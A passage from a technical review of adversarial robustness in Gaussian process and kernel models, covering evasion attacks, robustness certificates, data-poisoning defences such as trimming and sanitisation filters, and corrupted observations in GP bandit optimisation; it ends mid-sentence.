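From 2013 onwards, much of the research on attacks moved from training data to evasion, which alters the inputs to a trained model. Researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and they called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Gaussian processes looked like a possible defence because, with a squared exponential kernel, their predictions return to the prior far from the training data. An unusual input should therefore produce a large variance instead of a confident mistake.

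GP researchers already used the word "robustness" in other senses. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, and later Patanè and colleagues, study robustness to evasion, which they call adversarial robustness. Both groups list robustness to outliers and robustness to labelling errors as separate notions, and neither list includes deliberate poisoning.

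### Can the model's uncertainty expose an attack?

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness in Gaussian Process Hybrid Deep Networks*, put a GP on top of a neural network and trained the two together. The network turns an image into features, which the GP classifies. The GP's likelihood is a multi-class version of the flipping likelihood from the work on label noise, with a fixed error rate of 0.001.

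Bradshaw and colleagues first attacked their hybrid of a neural network and a GP with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's loss. On MNIST digits, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly than an ordinary network's as the shift grew. But the gradient of a curved function can point the wrong way, so this test could have made the hybrid look more robust than it was. They therefore also tested it on images designed to fool the ordinary network. The hybrid did better than that network on these images, but only about as well as a deeper network with no GP.

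The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Against the hybrid, it succeeded on 619 of 1,000 images. The successful changes were on average 0.529 larger in Euclidean distance than those needed for the ordinary network, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. That is an improvement, but the 381 failed searches do not prove that those images have no adversarial examples.

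The evidence for the hybrid was better on unfamiliar inputs. Bradshaw and colleagues trained both models on MNIST and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The hybrid was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network (27.6 against 30.4 per cent), but its average log-likelihood was −2.15, close to the −2.3 of a uniform guess among ten classes. The ordinary network scored −4.69 because it was often confidently wrong.

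In the same year, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that even simple thresholds on a GP's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later, largely the same group reached the opposite conclusion. The difference was that the attacks now took the uncertainty into account. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest change δ to an input x such that the classifier

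- gives the wrong class with a confidence above 0.95, and
- is no more uncertain at x + δ than it was at x.

Grosse and colleagues attacked GP classifiers optimised on 750 examples each, for spam, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing images. The attack succeeded every time, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty low as well required hardly any extra change to the inputs. For the digits 3 and 8, the average size of the change rose from 0.029 to 0.030. The same images also fooled a Bayesian neural network, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues concluded that confidence and uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence, which seems right for any attacker who knows about them.

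Neither a short nor a long length-scale was better against every attack. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) trained each classifier twice, once with a short length-scale and once with a long one that gave similar accuracy, then tested both versions on adversarial examples designed for other models. The short length-scale did better against crude attacks that change every feature at once, because these often push the input into regions with no training data, where a classifier with a long length-scale stays confident. The long length-scale did better against carefully optimised attacks, which exploit the wigglier decision boundary that a short length-scale produces.

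### Proving that no evasion exists

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe, so Blaas and colleagues computed the range of class probabilities that a GP classifier can produce across a box around a test input. In a two-class problem, if the probability of the predicted class stays above one half throughout the box, the box contains no adversarial examples.

The method is branch and bound. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on the lowest probability in the box, and gets an upper bound by evaluating the classifier at some point inside. If the two bounds are too far apart, it cuts the box in half and repeats this for each part, dropping parts that cannot contain the minimum. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops, and they come within any chosen tolerance of the true minimum in a finite number of steps.

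A simplified version works on the three-point example. Suppose that the recorded values at inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 1, −1 and 1, and that the sign of the predicted mean decides the class. With the usual kernel and a noise variance of 0.1, the mean is

μ(x) = 2.74 k(x, 0) − 3.93 k(x, 1) + 2.74 k(x, 2)

At input 0 it equals 0.73, so the class is +1. Adding the lowest value of each term over the interval from −0.3 to 0.3 gives a lower bound of −0.26. This negative bound doesn't show that a shift of up to 0.3 can change the class, because the three terms reach their lowest values at different inputs. Splitting the interval at 0 gives lower bounds of 0.43 for the left half and −0.09 for the right, so only a shift into the right half could still change the class. Splitting the right half again gives bounds of 0.34 and 0.04, which are both positive, so no shift of up to 0.3 can change the class. The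 true minimum over the interval is 0.19.

Regression needs only bounds on the mean, but classification also needs bounds on the posterior variance, which take much more work. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker can change. Patanè and colleagues therefore reduced the spam data from 57 features to 11, shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels, and let only the most important parts of each image vary. The guarantees don't cover an attacker who changes the rest of the image.

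For one point in a two-dimensional dataset and for some MNIST digits, the bounds showed that adversarial examples existed, but an attack based on the GP's gradient never found them, however far it moved the input. Near the two-dimensional point, the gradient led away from the class boundary. A low success rate for gradient attacks, which earlier tests relied on, is therefore weak evidence that a GP is safe.

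Blaas and colleagues also compared two ways of approximating the posterior, expectation propagation (EP) and the Laplace approximation. For 50 test points per dataset, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest class probability that could result from moving each feature they allowed to vary by up to 0.1. EP gave consistently smaller gaps. By this measure it was about five times as robust on the two-dimensional data and on MNIST 3 against 8, and the difference was smallest on spam. The later study added clothing images and found the same ordering on all four datasets.

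They suggest that EP is more robust because it is more accurate. To check this, they measured how far each approximation was from a reference, a long sampling run. The average distance was 1.04 for Laplace and 0.14 for EP on the two-dimensional data, 0.52 and 0.32 on MNIST, and 0.35 and 0.32 on spam. The pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only three datasets. A model whose probabilities hardly vary can also score well on this measure, whether or not its predictions are right. Still, EP needs little extra computation, and a user who cares about evasion has a reason to prefer it.

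### When the attacker can change only a few features

In *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can change a few features by any amount within the allowed range. For example, a spammer may control only some of the words that a filter examines, and somebody with a sticker can alter only part of a road sign. Their guarantee covers every possible starting input, whereas branch and bound has to run again for each test input.

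Only confident mistakes count, meaning those in which the latent mean moves from the 5th percentile of its values at the training points to the 95th, or the reverse. For each feature, the calculation bounds how far changing that feature alone can move the latent mean from any starting input. It then adds these bounds, largest first, until the total reaches the distance between the two percentiles. A confident mistake requires changing at least as many features as there are bounds in that sum.

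The table gives their results for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1 with 475 pixels and 1,000 training images, summarised by four representative points.

| Length-scale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 58 |

The other results were more modest. For credit applications with 14 features, a GP classifier needed at least three changes and logistic regression only one. On spam, neither classifier had a useful guarantee, since changing one feature might have been enough. In a separate digit experiment, the bound was three pixels and an attack succeeded with five, so the true minimum was between three and five.

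Smoothness explains much of this. When Smith and colleagues replaced the squared exponential kernel with the rougher exponential kernel on another digit task, the method could no longer rule out that changing a single pixel would cause a confident mistake. Adding representative points to the credit model also made it more flexible and weakened its guarantee. A random search over five million pairs of inputs confirmed that the more flexible credit models could fail after a single change.

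All of these guarantees assume that the training data are sound. Smith and colleagues explicitly assume that the model has been trained on "trusted data".

### Two attacks on the same formula

The GP mean at a test input is k∗ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y. With the hyperparameters fixed, evasion changes only k∗, the similarities between the test input and the training inputs, while a corrupted recorded value changes only y.

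Consider evasion first. The smoothness of the learned function limits the damage. For a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, moving the test input by a distance d changes the prediction by at most

‖μ‖ d

where ‖μ‖ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises, here applied to the fitted curve. With a length-scale of ℓ, the limit is ‖μ‖ d/ℓ. In the three-point example with clean values of 1, 1 and 1, the norm is 1.22, so a move of 0.1 changes the prediction by at most 0.12. The steepest slope anywhere on the curve is in fact 0.52, which would give a change of about 0.05.

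Corrupted values change the prediction by Σ aᵢ(x∗) Δyᵢ, where Δyᵢ is the error in value i. The prediction weights aᵢ(x∗) limit the effect of each unit of error, but the model does not limit the size of the error. The smoothness of the clean curve gives no protection because the attack replaces that curve with another. If the middle value becomes 100, the norm rises from 1.22 to 117 and the steepest slope from 0.52 to about 99. A corrupted value can therefore also make later evasion far easier.

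Poisoning also affects more predictions than evasion. An evasion attacker has to alter each input separately and leaves all other predictions unchanged, whereas a poisoned dataset changes every later prediction, including those for people who have no contact with the attacker. At input 4, two units beyond the nearest training point, the wrong middle value moves the prediction from 0.11 to −10.8.

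A certificate against evasion can be valid even when the predicted class is wrong. In the example with values 1, −1 and 1, suppose that −1 is a flipped label. The model then wrongly assigns class −1 to every input between 0.40 and 1.60. Branch and bound would prove that shifting input 1 by up to 0.59 does not change its predicted class.

Defending a model against evasion can also make it easier to poison. Grosse and colleagues describe a classifier that no small change to an input can fool. It gives an input the label of a nearby training point and rejects any input that is not close to one. A GP behaves like this if its length-scale is so short that the training points have no similarity to one another, and if it rejects inputs far from all of them. But each prediction then depends on a single label, so an attacker who adds one false point controls every prediction in that point's neighbourhood.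 Such a model also does not generalise beyond the neighbourhoods of its training points.

### What the variance can and cannot detect

A GP's uncertainty reacts differently to the two threats because, with fixed hyperparameters, the posterior variance in GP regression depends on k∗ but not on y, as the dropped decimal point showed. The variance can therefore rise when a test input moves away from the data, but not when a recorded value is wrong. The table starts from the clean three-point example.

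| Change | Prediction | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| None, test input 1 | 0.996 | 0.080 |
| Test input moved to 3 | 0.494 | 0.606 |
| Test input moved to 4 | 0.108 | 0.977 |
| Middle value changed to 100, test input 1 | 80.4 | 0.080 |

A variance threshold of 0.5 would catch both moved inputs but miss the corrupted value. Researchers on sequential learning do use the variance in a bound on how much harm a given total amount of corruption can do, but the user has to supply that amount.

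Even for evasion, high predictive variance reveals an attack only if the attacker leaves the region that the training data cover. In the example with the flipped middle label, moving a test input from 0 to 0.5 changes the predicted mean from 0.73 to −0.16, and therefore the class. The variance falls slightly, from 0.086 to 0.082, because the new input lies between two training points. The high-confidence attacks of 2018 show that real classifiers have similar weaknesses.

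The most important exception to the rule that the variance does not depend on the recorded values is refitting. If the user refits the noise variance to data that include the value of 100, the posterior variance at input 1 rises from 0.080 to almost 1. This warns the user of a problem, but the variance rises at every input alike, so it does not show which value is wrong. An attacker who makes smaller changes, or several that agree with one another, may produce no such warning.

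Non-Gaussian likelihoods are another exception. With Student-t noise, the approximate variance depends on the residuals, so an outlier can raise it. In classification, the Laplace approximation replaces each label's likelihood with a Gaussian factor whose width depends on the fitted latent function, and therefore on the labels. A wrong label does not always raise the variance, however. With the logistic link and the same kernel, flipping the middle of three positive labels lowers the latent variance at that input from 0.73 to 0.71, because conflicting labels push the latent function towards zero, where the logistic likelihood is most informative.

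The class probability gives a better signal in this case, falling from about 0.66 to 0.51. But it falls because the labels disagree, so if an attacker flips all the labels in a neighbourhood, the classifier will be as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one.

Corrupted inputs, unlike corrupted values, enter K and k∗ and so can change the variance directly. To detect a wrong value in ordinary GP regression, the user has to compare it with what the other data predict.

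### How wrong labels open the way to evasion

Evasion and corrupted labels are separate threats, but corrupted labels can make a model vulnerable to evasion. A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, makes errors in small regions around the mislabelled points. Few ordinary test inputs may fall in these regions, so test accuracy can remain high. An attacker can still cause an error by shifting an input into a nearby region.

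In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) identified label noise as one cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples. They found wrong labels in standard image collections, including MNIST, and networks trained to resist evasion failed to fit some of those labels. Removing the wrong labels did not by itself make a network robust, so label noise cannot be the only cause.

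Their theorem assumed that much of the data falls into small balls, each containing inputs of only one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. They define adversarial risk as the probability that an attacker who can move a test input by up to ρ can make the classifier wrong. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all the data, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

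(8N/η) log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter. The proof relies on the fact that, with enough data, most of the well-populated balls contain a mislabelled example. Any test input in the same ball is then within ρ of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

The theorem holds for any type of classifier, including kernel models, but the number of training examples it requires depends strongly on the input dimension. With ρ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 9,600 examples for inputs spread over an interval of length 1, and about 133,000 for a unit square, with distance measured by the largest change in either coordinate. For MNIST images with ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it requires more than 10⁷⁸⁴, although experiments show a strong effect with 50,000.

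They also prove that no general theorem can do much better. For some high-dimensional data, a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and still be wrong only in tiny regions that almost no test input can reach. The strong effect in practice must therefore come from the structure of the data and how real models generalise.

This can happen because a kernel model spreads the influence of a wrong label over a distance set by the length-scale. In the three-point example with clean labels, the predicted mean is positive everywhere, so no shift of the input can produce class −1. Flipping the middle label creates a region 1.2 units wide where the model predicts class −1, and an input at 0 has to move only slightly more than 0.40 to reach it.

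The theorem does not apply when a kernel model leaves some labels unfitted, as many can. In this example, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to above about 1.9 removes the wrong region. Similarly, an SVM with a small C can leave some training points on the wrong side of its boundary. GPs with very little assumed noise and SVMs with a large C are most at risk.

Paleka and Sanyal also report that, for models that fit every label, uniformly random flips cause almost as much adversarial risk as the worst possible flips at the same rate, given slightly more data and a slightly larger ρ. This is compatible with the SVM experiments, where chosen flips did far more damage than random ones, because those experiments measured errors on unaltered test inputs, where scattered flips partly cancel. An evasion attacker can search for the nearest wrong region, which is easier to find when errors are widely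 scattered. In Paleka and Sanyal's tests, mistakes by human annotators did less harm than random flips at the same rate.

A similar result holds for regression, which is closer to kernel methods. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more features than examples, using the smallest-norm coefficients that fit the noisy data exactly. Under certain conditions on the data, the ordinary prediction error goes to zero as the dataset grows, so researchers call this overfitting benign. Hao and Zhang prove that the error under attack still grows without limit unless the noise is very small.

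The norm again explains this. If an attacker can move the input by up to r, the expected squared error under attack is at least the ordinary error plus r²‖θ‖², averaged over the noise. Fitting noise requires many small adjustments in different directions. Their effects nearly cancel for a typical input, but every adjustment adds to the norm, and an attacker can choose the direction in which their effects add up. Without noise, the fitted coefficients are a projection of the true ones, so their norm stays bounded.

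Ridge regression penalises the norm, but Hao and Zhang show that under further conditions, including a signal spread over many features, no choice of penalty makes both the ordinary error and the error under attack small. A penalty large enough to protect against evasion also suppresses part of the signal.

Their linear result does not automatically carry over to a GP with a squared exponential kernel. The attacker can move the features of a linear model in any direction, but in a kernel model the attacker moves the original input, so the kernel's features can change only in ways that some real input produces. The norm therefore gives an upper limit on the damage from evasion, but the attacker may not be able to reach that limit even when the norm is large. Hao and Zhang had to treat the neural tangent kernel separately, and they found the same growth in the error under attack for a two-layer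 network in that regime.

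## Filtering suspect training points, 2017 to 2026

Data sanitisation removes suspect points before or during training. In GP regression, each point is judged against the model's prediction from the other points, which may also be corrupted.

### Leaving out one point at a time

The leave-one-out residual of a training point is the difference between its recorded value and the prediction of a model trained on all the other points. Computing it for n points seems to require n separate fits, but in GP regression one is enough. With M = (K + s²I)⁻¹, the residual of point i and the variance of the recorded value under the model trained without it are

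eᵢ = (My)ᵢ / Mᵢᵢ

vᵢ = 1 / Mᵢᵢ

*Detecting Label Noise via Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Tang, Zhu and de Jong, 2021) uses these formulas to look for corrupted values in scientific data. A point is suspect if its residual is many times the standard deviation √vᵢ.

In the three-point example with the middle value recorded as 100, the two outer points predict 0.98 at input 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the false value is 139 standard deviations from the prediction. The ordinary residual is much less revealing. It is only 19.6, because the false value pulls the fitted curve up to 80.4. The ordinary residual equals the leave-one-out residual multiplied by one minus the point's weight in its own prediction, and that weight is 0.802 here.

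The two correct values also look suspicious, at about 81 standard deviations each, because the false value helps to predict them. Statisticians call this swamping. Deleting every suspicious point would remove the whole dataset, but deleting only the worst one and recalculating solves the problem here.

That remedy fails if false values agree with one another. Suppose the data contain all three correct values of 1 and two false points at input 1, each with the value 100. When the filter leaves out one false point, the other still pulls the prediction up to 45. Each false value is then 145 standard deviations from its prediction, but the correct value at the same input is 232 from its own. A filter that repeatedly deletes the point furthest from its prediction, measured this way, removes all three correct values before either false one.

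Leaving out both false points together would expose them. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) extends the closed formulas to groups of points, partly because of known problems with leaving out one at a time. But the user still has to choose which points to group, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size.

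Tang and colleagues instead give every recorded value its own noise variance and choose all the variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. At the optimum, no leave-one-out residual exceeds its standard deviation. In the example with a single false value, if the outer variances stay at 0.1, the variance for the false value rises to about 9,800 and the prediction at input 1 returns to 0.99. In three synthetic tests, with 10 of 24, 20 of 30 and 33 of 50 values corrupted, the method identified noisy values better than a single noise variance or one that changes smoothly with the input. However, the corruption was random noise, which rarely produces false values that agree with each other. The optimisation is also non-convex, so the answer can depend on the starting point.

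### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

In classification, a filter can correct a suspect label instead of deleting the point. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, find the k nearest neighbours of each training point. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, they give the point that label. They expected the most harmful flips to lie far from the class boundary, where most of a flipped point's neighbours have correct labels.

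They tested the method with a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the breast cancer and spam data, and slightly above it on the digits. On clean data, relabelling raised the error a little, probably by changing correct labels where the classes overlap.

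Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter. The training set was the same size, so a defender with that much trusted data could train on it instead. The method may be more useful when the trusted set is much smaller than the training set, but these experiments did not include that case.

Relabelling can also make a prediction worse. In the earlier example, 15 training points with equal weights determined a prediction. If an attacker flips five of their labels, and the 15 points are one another's nearest neighbours, relabelling corrects all five. If the attacker flips ten, relabelling flips the remaining five correct labels, and the prediction falls from −0.33 to −1. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that detecting coordinated attack points would require more advanced methods.

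### Trimmed fitting

Trimming combines filtering with training. The best-known version in security research is TRIM, which Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed for linear regression. Suppose that the defender has N training points and believes that p of them are false. The algorithm is:

1. Choose N − p points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of each of the N points under this fit.
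3. Keep the N − p points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither choosing the points nor refitting can increase the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the algorithm always stops. The subset it stops at may not be the best one.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a model trained on the best subset. Let n be the number of clean points, p the number of false points and α = p/n. The clean data are one of the candidate subsets, so the best subset has a loss no higher than theirs. At least (1 − α)n of its points are clean, because only p can be false. The average squared error on those clean points is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25.

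This argument doesn't require a linear model, so it also holds for kernel ridge regression, but it offers less protection there. The fit may ignore up to αn clean points, and they could all lie in one region. A linear model that fits the rest of the data will usually be about right in that region too, whereas a flexible kernel model may be completely wrong there.

The experiments used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, house prices and loan interest rates. False points made up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training data, and the strongest attacks multiplied the mean squared error by up to 156. With 20 per cent of the data poisoned, one model's predicted warfarin doses changed by a median of 139 per cent. TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of its unpoisoned level on every dataset. Older robust methods did much worse, and in one case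 Huber regression had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model.

However, all four models were linear, and TRIM was given the exact number of false points. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that this number matters a great deal. If it is set too low, false points stay in the training set, and if it is too high, TRIM discards good data. Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing a setting, is unreliable here because the validation data may also be poisoned.

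iTrim runs TRIM at increasing assumed poisoning rates and records the training loss for each. As the rate rises, the loss falls steeply until the poisoned points have been removed, then only slightly, so iTrim selects the first rate beyond which the loss barely falls.

Müller and colleagues also extended the evidence to kernel models. They point out that an earlier attack on linear regression had little effect on non-linear models because it put false points where there were few real ones, so a flexible model could fit both sets of points. Their attack instead adds points that contradict nearby real data. The attacker needs a similar dataset but does not need to know the training data or the type of model. Across 26 datasets, adding 4 per cent of false points roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models, including kernel ridge regression.

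The table shows the mean absolute error on the warfarin data with 2 per cent false points, about as much data as each of the 59 contributors supplied on average.

| Model | Clean data | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Linear ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
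| Linear Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

Filtering repaired the kernel ridge model completely, and should do the same for the equivalent GP mean. But against Müller and colleagues' attack, Huber regression did almost as well without filtering, although it had failed badly in the 2018 experiments. It probably withstood this attack because the attack uses extreme target values, which a loss with a bounded slope handles well. The attack is therefore a fairly easy test for a filter. iTrim also depends on a visible change in the training loss, which false points with small residuals would not produce.

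### Trimming in Gaussian processes

Statisticians developed trimmed GPs for accidental outliers. Li, Li and Shao (2020), in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression Based on Iterative Trimming*, fit a standard GP to all the data and divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation. With their recommended settings, they refit it to the best 83 per cent of the points, then the best 67 per cent, and then twice to the best half. Every round selects from the full dataset, so a point discarded too early can return.

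Trimming half of the data discards many good points, so a last step restores most of them. Trimming also removes the largest residuals, which makes the sample variance too small. To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by 2.65 for Gaussian noise and a sample trimmed to one half. They then keep every point within 2.24 corrected standard deviations and refit. The user does not have to supply the number of outliers, but the method assumes that they make up less than half of the data.

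Li and colleagues compared the trimmed GP with a standard GP and one with Student-t noise, using the test function from Neal's 1997 study. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in units of 0.032, averaged over 50 datasets of 100 points. The last column is for a GP trained on the good points alone.

| Outliers | Standard GP | Student-t GP | Trimmed GP | Good points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
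| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 15%, mostly in one direction | 11 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 15%, extreme | 15 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The trimmed GP was slightly worse than the Student-t model when there were few outliers and clearly better when there were many. In a simulated astronomy problem where about 30 per cent of the stars were outliers, its error was less than half that of the Student-t model. It took only 3.5 to 5 times as long as a standard GP.

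None of the tests of the trimming procedure involved an attacker. On some datasets it failed locally, because outliers outnumbered the good points in one area, usually near the edge of the data, and the curve followed them. Li and colleagues also warn that the first few rounds inevitably suffer from swamping and from masking, in which outliers hide one another. In rare cases the whole procedure breaks down. For difficult data, they recommend more gradual trimming and limits on the hyperparameters.

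Andrade and Takeda (2023), in *Robust Gaussian process regression with the trimmed marginal likelihood*, look for the set of points whose removal gives the remaining data the highest marginal likelihood, rather than judging points one at a time. In the original three-point example, removing the value of 100 raises the log marginal likelihood from about −9,700 to −2.7, while removing a correct value raises it only to about −6,500. With two false points that agree, a search allowed to remove two points would correctly choose that pair, although repeated leave-one-out deletion fails.

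There are too many subsets to check them all, so in practice the search has to be approximate. The criterion needs no probability model for the outliers, and in tests it detected several kinds of outlier better than popular alternatives. But a high marginal likelihood means only that the remaining points agree under the chosen kernel. Andrade and Takeda themselves describe outlier detection in non-linear regression as ambiguous.

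### Bounding the damage that gets through a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to bound the damage any attack could do instead of testing known attacks. They assume that an attacker adds εn false points to n clean ones. The defender then removes all points outside a permitted region and trains an SVM on the rest.

Pick any classifier f and add up two quantities:

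(average loss of f on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of f at any permitted point)

The trained SVM minimises the total loss on the clean and false points together, so its total loss divided by n cannot exceed this sum. Its average loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed the sum either, because losses are never negative. Every choice of f gives a valid bound, and an algorithm searches for the lowest one. The bound is low if some classifier fits the clean data well and has a small loss at every point that could pass the filter.

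To apply this bound to test data, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test loss to be close, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. Calculating the bound also requires clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so they present it as a way to assess defences at the design stage. The bound applies to the average loss, whereas the certificates for flipped labels developed from 2020 onwards apply to individual predictions.

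Their filter removes points far from the average of their class. They first studied an ideal version that uses the true class averages, with linear SVMs throughout. For the digits 1 and 7, no attack could push the error above 7 per cent, even by adding 30 per cent of false points (ε = 0.3), and the attacks they tried reached at most 4 per cent. For photographs of dogs and fish, the bound was 10 per cent. On IMDB film reviews, adding 3 per cent of false points raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent despite the ideal filter. The reviews have tens of thousands of mostly irrelevant features, which give an attacker many ways to construct harmful points that the filter accepts.

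A real filter has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data, so the attacker can also move the permitted region. With ε = 0.3, the error on the digits rose to 40 per cent, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 7 per cent for the ideal filter. The digit classifier remained safe for ε up to 0.05.

The same inequality applies to kernel SVMs, but its second term is much harder to compute. The worst permitted point is easy to find for a linear classifier, but with a squared exponential kernel the loss can have many separate peaks across the input space.

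### Poison that looks normal

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters against attacks designed to evade them. The filters used measures such as distance to class averages, distance to nearest neighbours and training loss. Adding 3 per cent of poisoned points raised the error of a linear SVM from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam data and from 12 to 29 per cent on the IMDB reviews. Older attacks that were not designed to evade filters were ineffective against the same defences, so testing only with those attacks would have made the defences look secure.

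A filter measures how unusual each point is, but the harm depends on the combined effect of all the false points. In the example with 15 equally weighted neighbours, suppose the true values are all zero, the noise standard deviation is 0.32, and the filter removes any point more than 2.24 standard deviations, or 0.71, from the fitted curve. Five false values that err in the same direction can each be as high as 1.06 and still pass, because together they move the prediction by 0.35, which brings them within 0.71 of the curve.

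The filter still limits the shift in the prediction, which five false values could otherwise move by any amount. But a shift of 0.35 is enough to change many decisions, and the protection fails as the number of false values grows. Once eight of the 15 values are false and equal, the correct ones lie further from the curve and become the first candidates for removal. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate the false points.

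They also found that stronger regularisation limits the effect of each point but can make a classifier more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit a small group of false points without losing accuracy elsewhere.

The evidence on regression is similar. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues reported tests on loan, heart disease, housing and household energy data in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attacks give up some damage to be harder to detect, and the attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use. TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a filter based on how strongly each point pulls on the model's parameters, gave poor protection. Against the attacks that were hardest to detect, most of these defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all, because a filter that misses the poisoned points still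 removes good ones. The tests covered linear regression and neural networks but no kernel models.

### What defenders can do

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a filter that rejects points too many predictive standard deviations from the mean prediction of a Bayesian linear regression, which is a GP with a linear kernel. BayesClean learns the noise variance from the data, so the accepted band widens when false points fit badly, and the user does not have to guess how many points are false. It did better than most other filters when more than 20 to 30 per cent of the points were false, and about as well at lower rates. However, the attacks were designed against an undefended model, so the tests do not measure how well BayesClean works against an attacker who knows about it. Koh and colleagues argue that defenders should test against such attackers.

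A defender can also build a filter from trusted data, so that it does not depend on the poison. In GP regression, the defender can fit the model to the trusted points alone and check every other value against its predictions. How much this catches depends on how many trusted points are nearby. With trusted values of 1 at inputs 0 and 2, for example, a cut-off of two standard deviations would accept any value between −0.44 and 2.40 at input 1. This would exclude a misplaced decimal point, but a careful attacker could choose a value within the range. In the 2026 experiments, a method that used a small trusted set did well on most of the datasets but poorly on the Boston housing data.

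Other methods avoid having to decide whether to keep or remove a point. Altamirano and colleagues, for instance, reduce the weight of suspect values instead of deleting them. Wrongly suspecting a good value then does less harm, but the method still relies on some assumption about what a normal value looks like.

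## Corrupted observations in sequential learning with Gaussian processes, 2018 to 2026

Filters and robust fits start from an existing dataset, whereas Bayesian optimisation collects its data as it goes. It searches for the input with the highest value of an unknown function, such as the best settings for a walking robot, when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. After every measurement, the algorithm updates a GP and uses its mean and variance to choose the next input. Theorists call the problem a GP bandit when every measurement also earns a reward, so that poor choices along the way count against the learner. In this setting, a false value distorts the predictions and can also steer later measurements away from the inputs where they would expose the error. The theory of deliberately corrupted GP data is most developed for these sequential problems.

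### How one false value can mislead a search

A standard algorithm, GP-UCB, measures where the upper confidence limit μ(x) + βσ(x) is highest. Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the posterior mean and standard deviation, and β sets the width of the confidence interval. The limit is high where the posterior mean is high and where the model has little data.

Suppose there are only two inputs, A with a true value of 1 and B with a true value of 0.5, too far apart to affect each other's predictions. The prior variance is 1, the model's noise variance is 0.1, β is 2, and the measurements happen to contain no random noise. The algorithm measures A first, and an attacker changes the recorded value from 1 to −3. The upper limit at A drops to −2.1. At B it is 1.06 after one measurement and then falls towards 0.5, so it stays above the limit at A. The algorithm therefore keeps measuring B for ever, and all the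 later data are correct but none come from A.

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, show the same failure on a smooth curve, where GP-UCB stopped sampling near the true maximum early on and did not return in the 50 measurements shown. They describe an attack by its corruption budget C. If the attacker changes measurement t by cₜ, the sum of |cₜ| over all T measurements cannot exceed C. This allows one large error or many small ones. In the two-input example, C is 4.

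They judge the learner by its regret,

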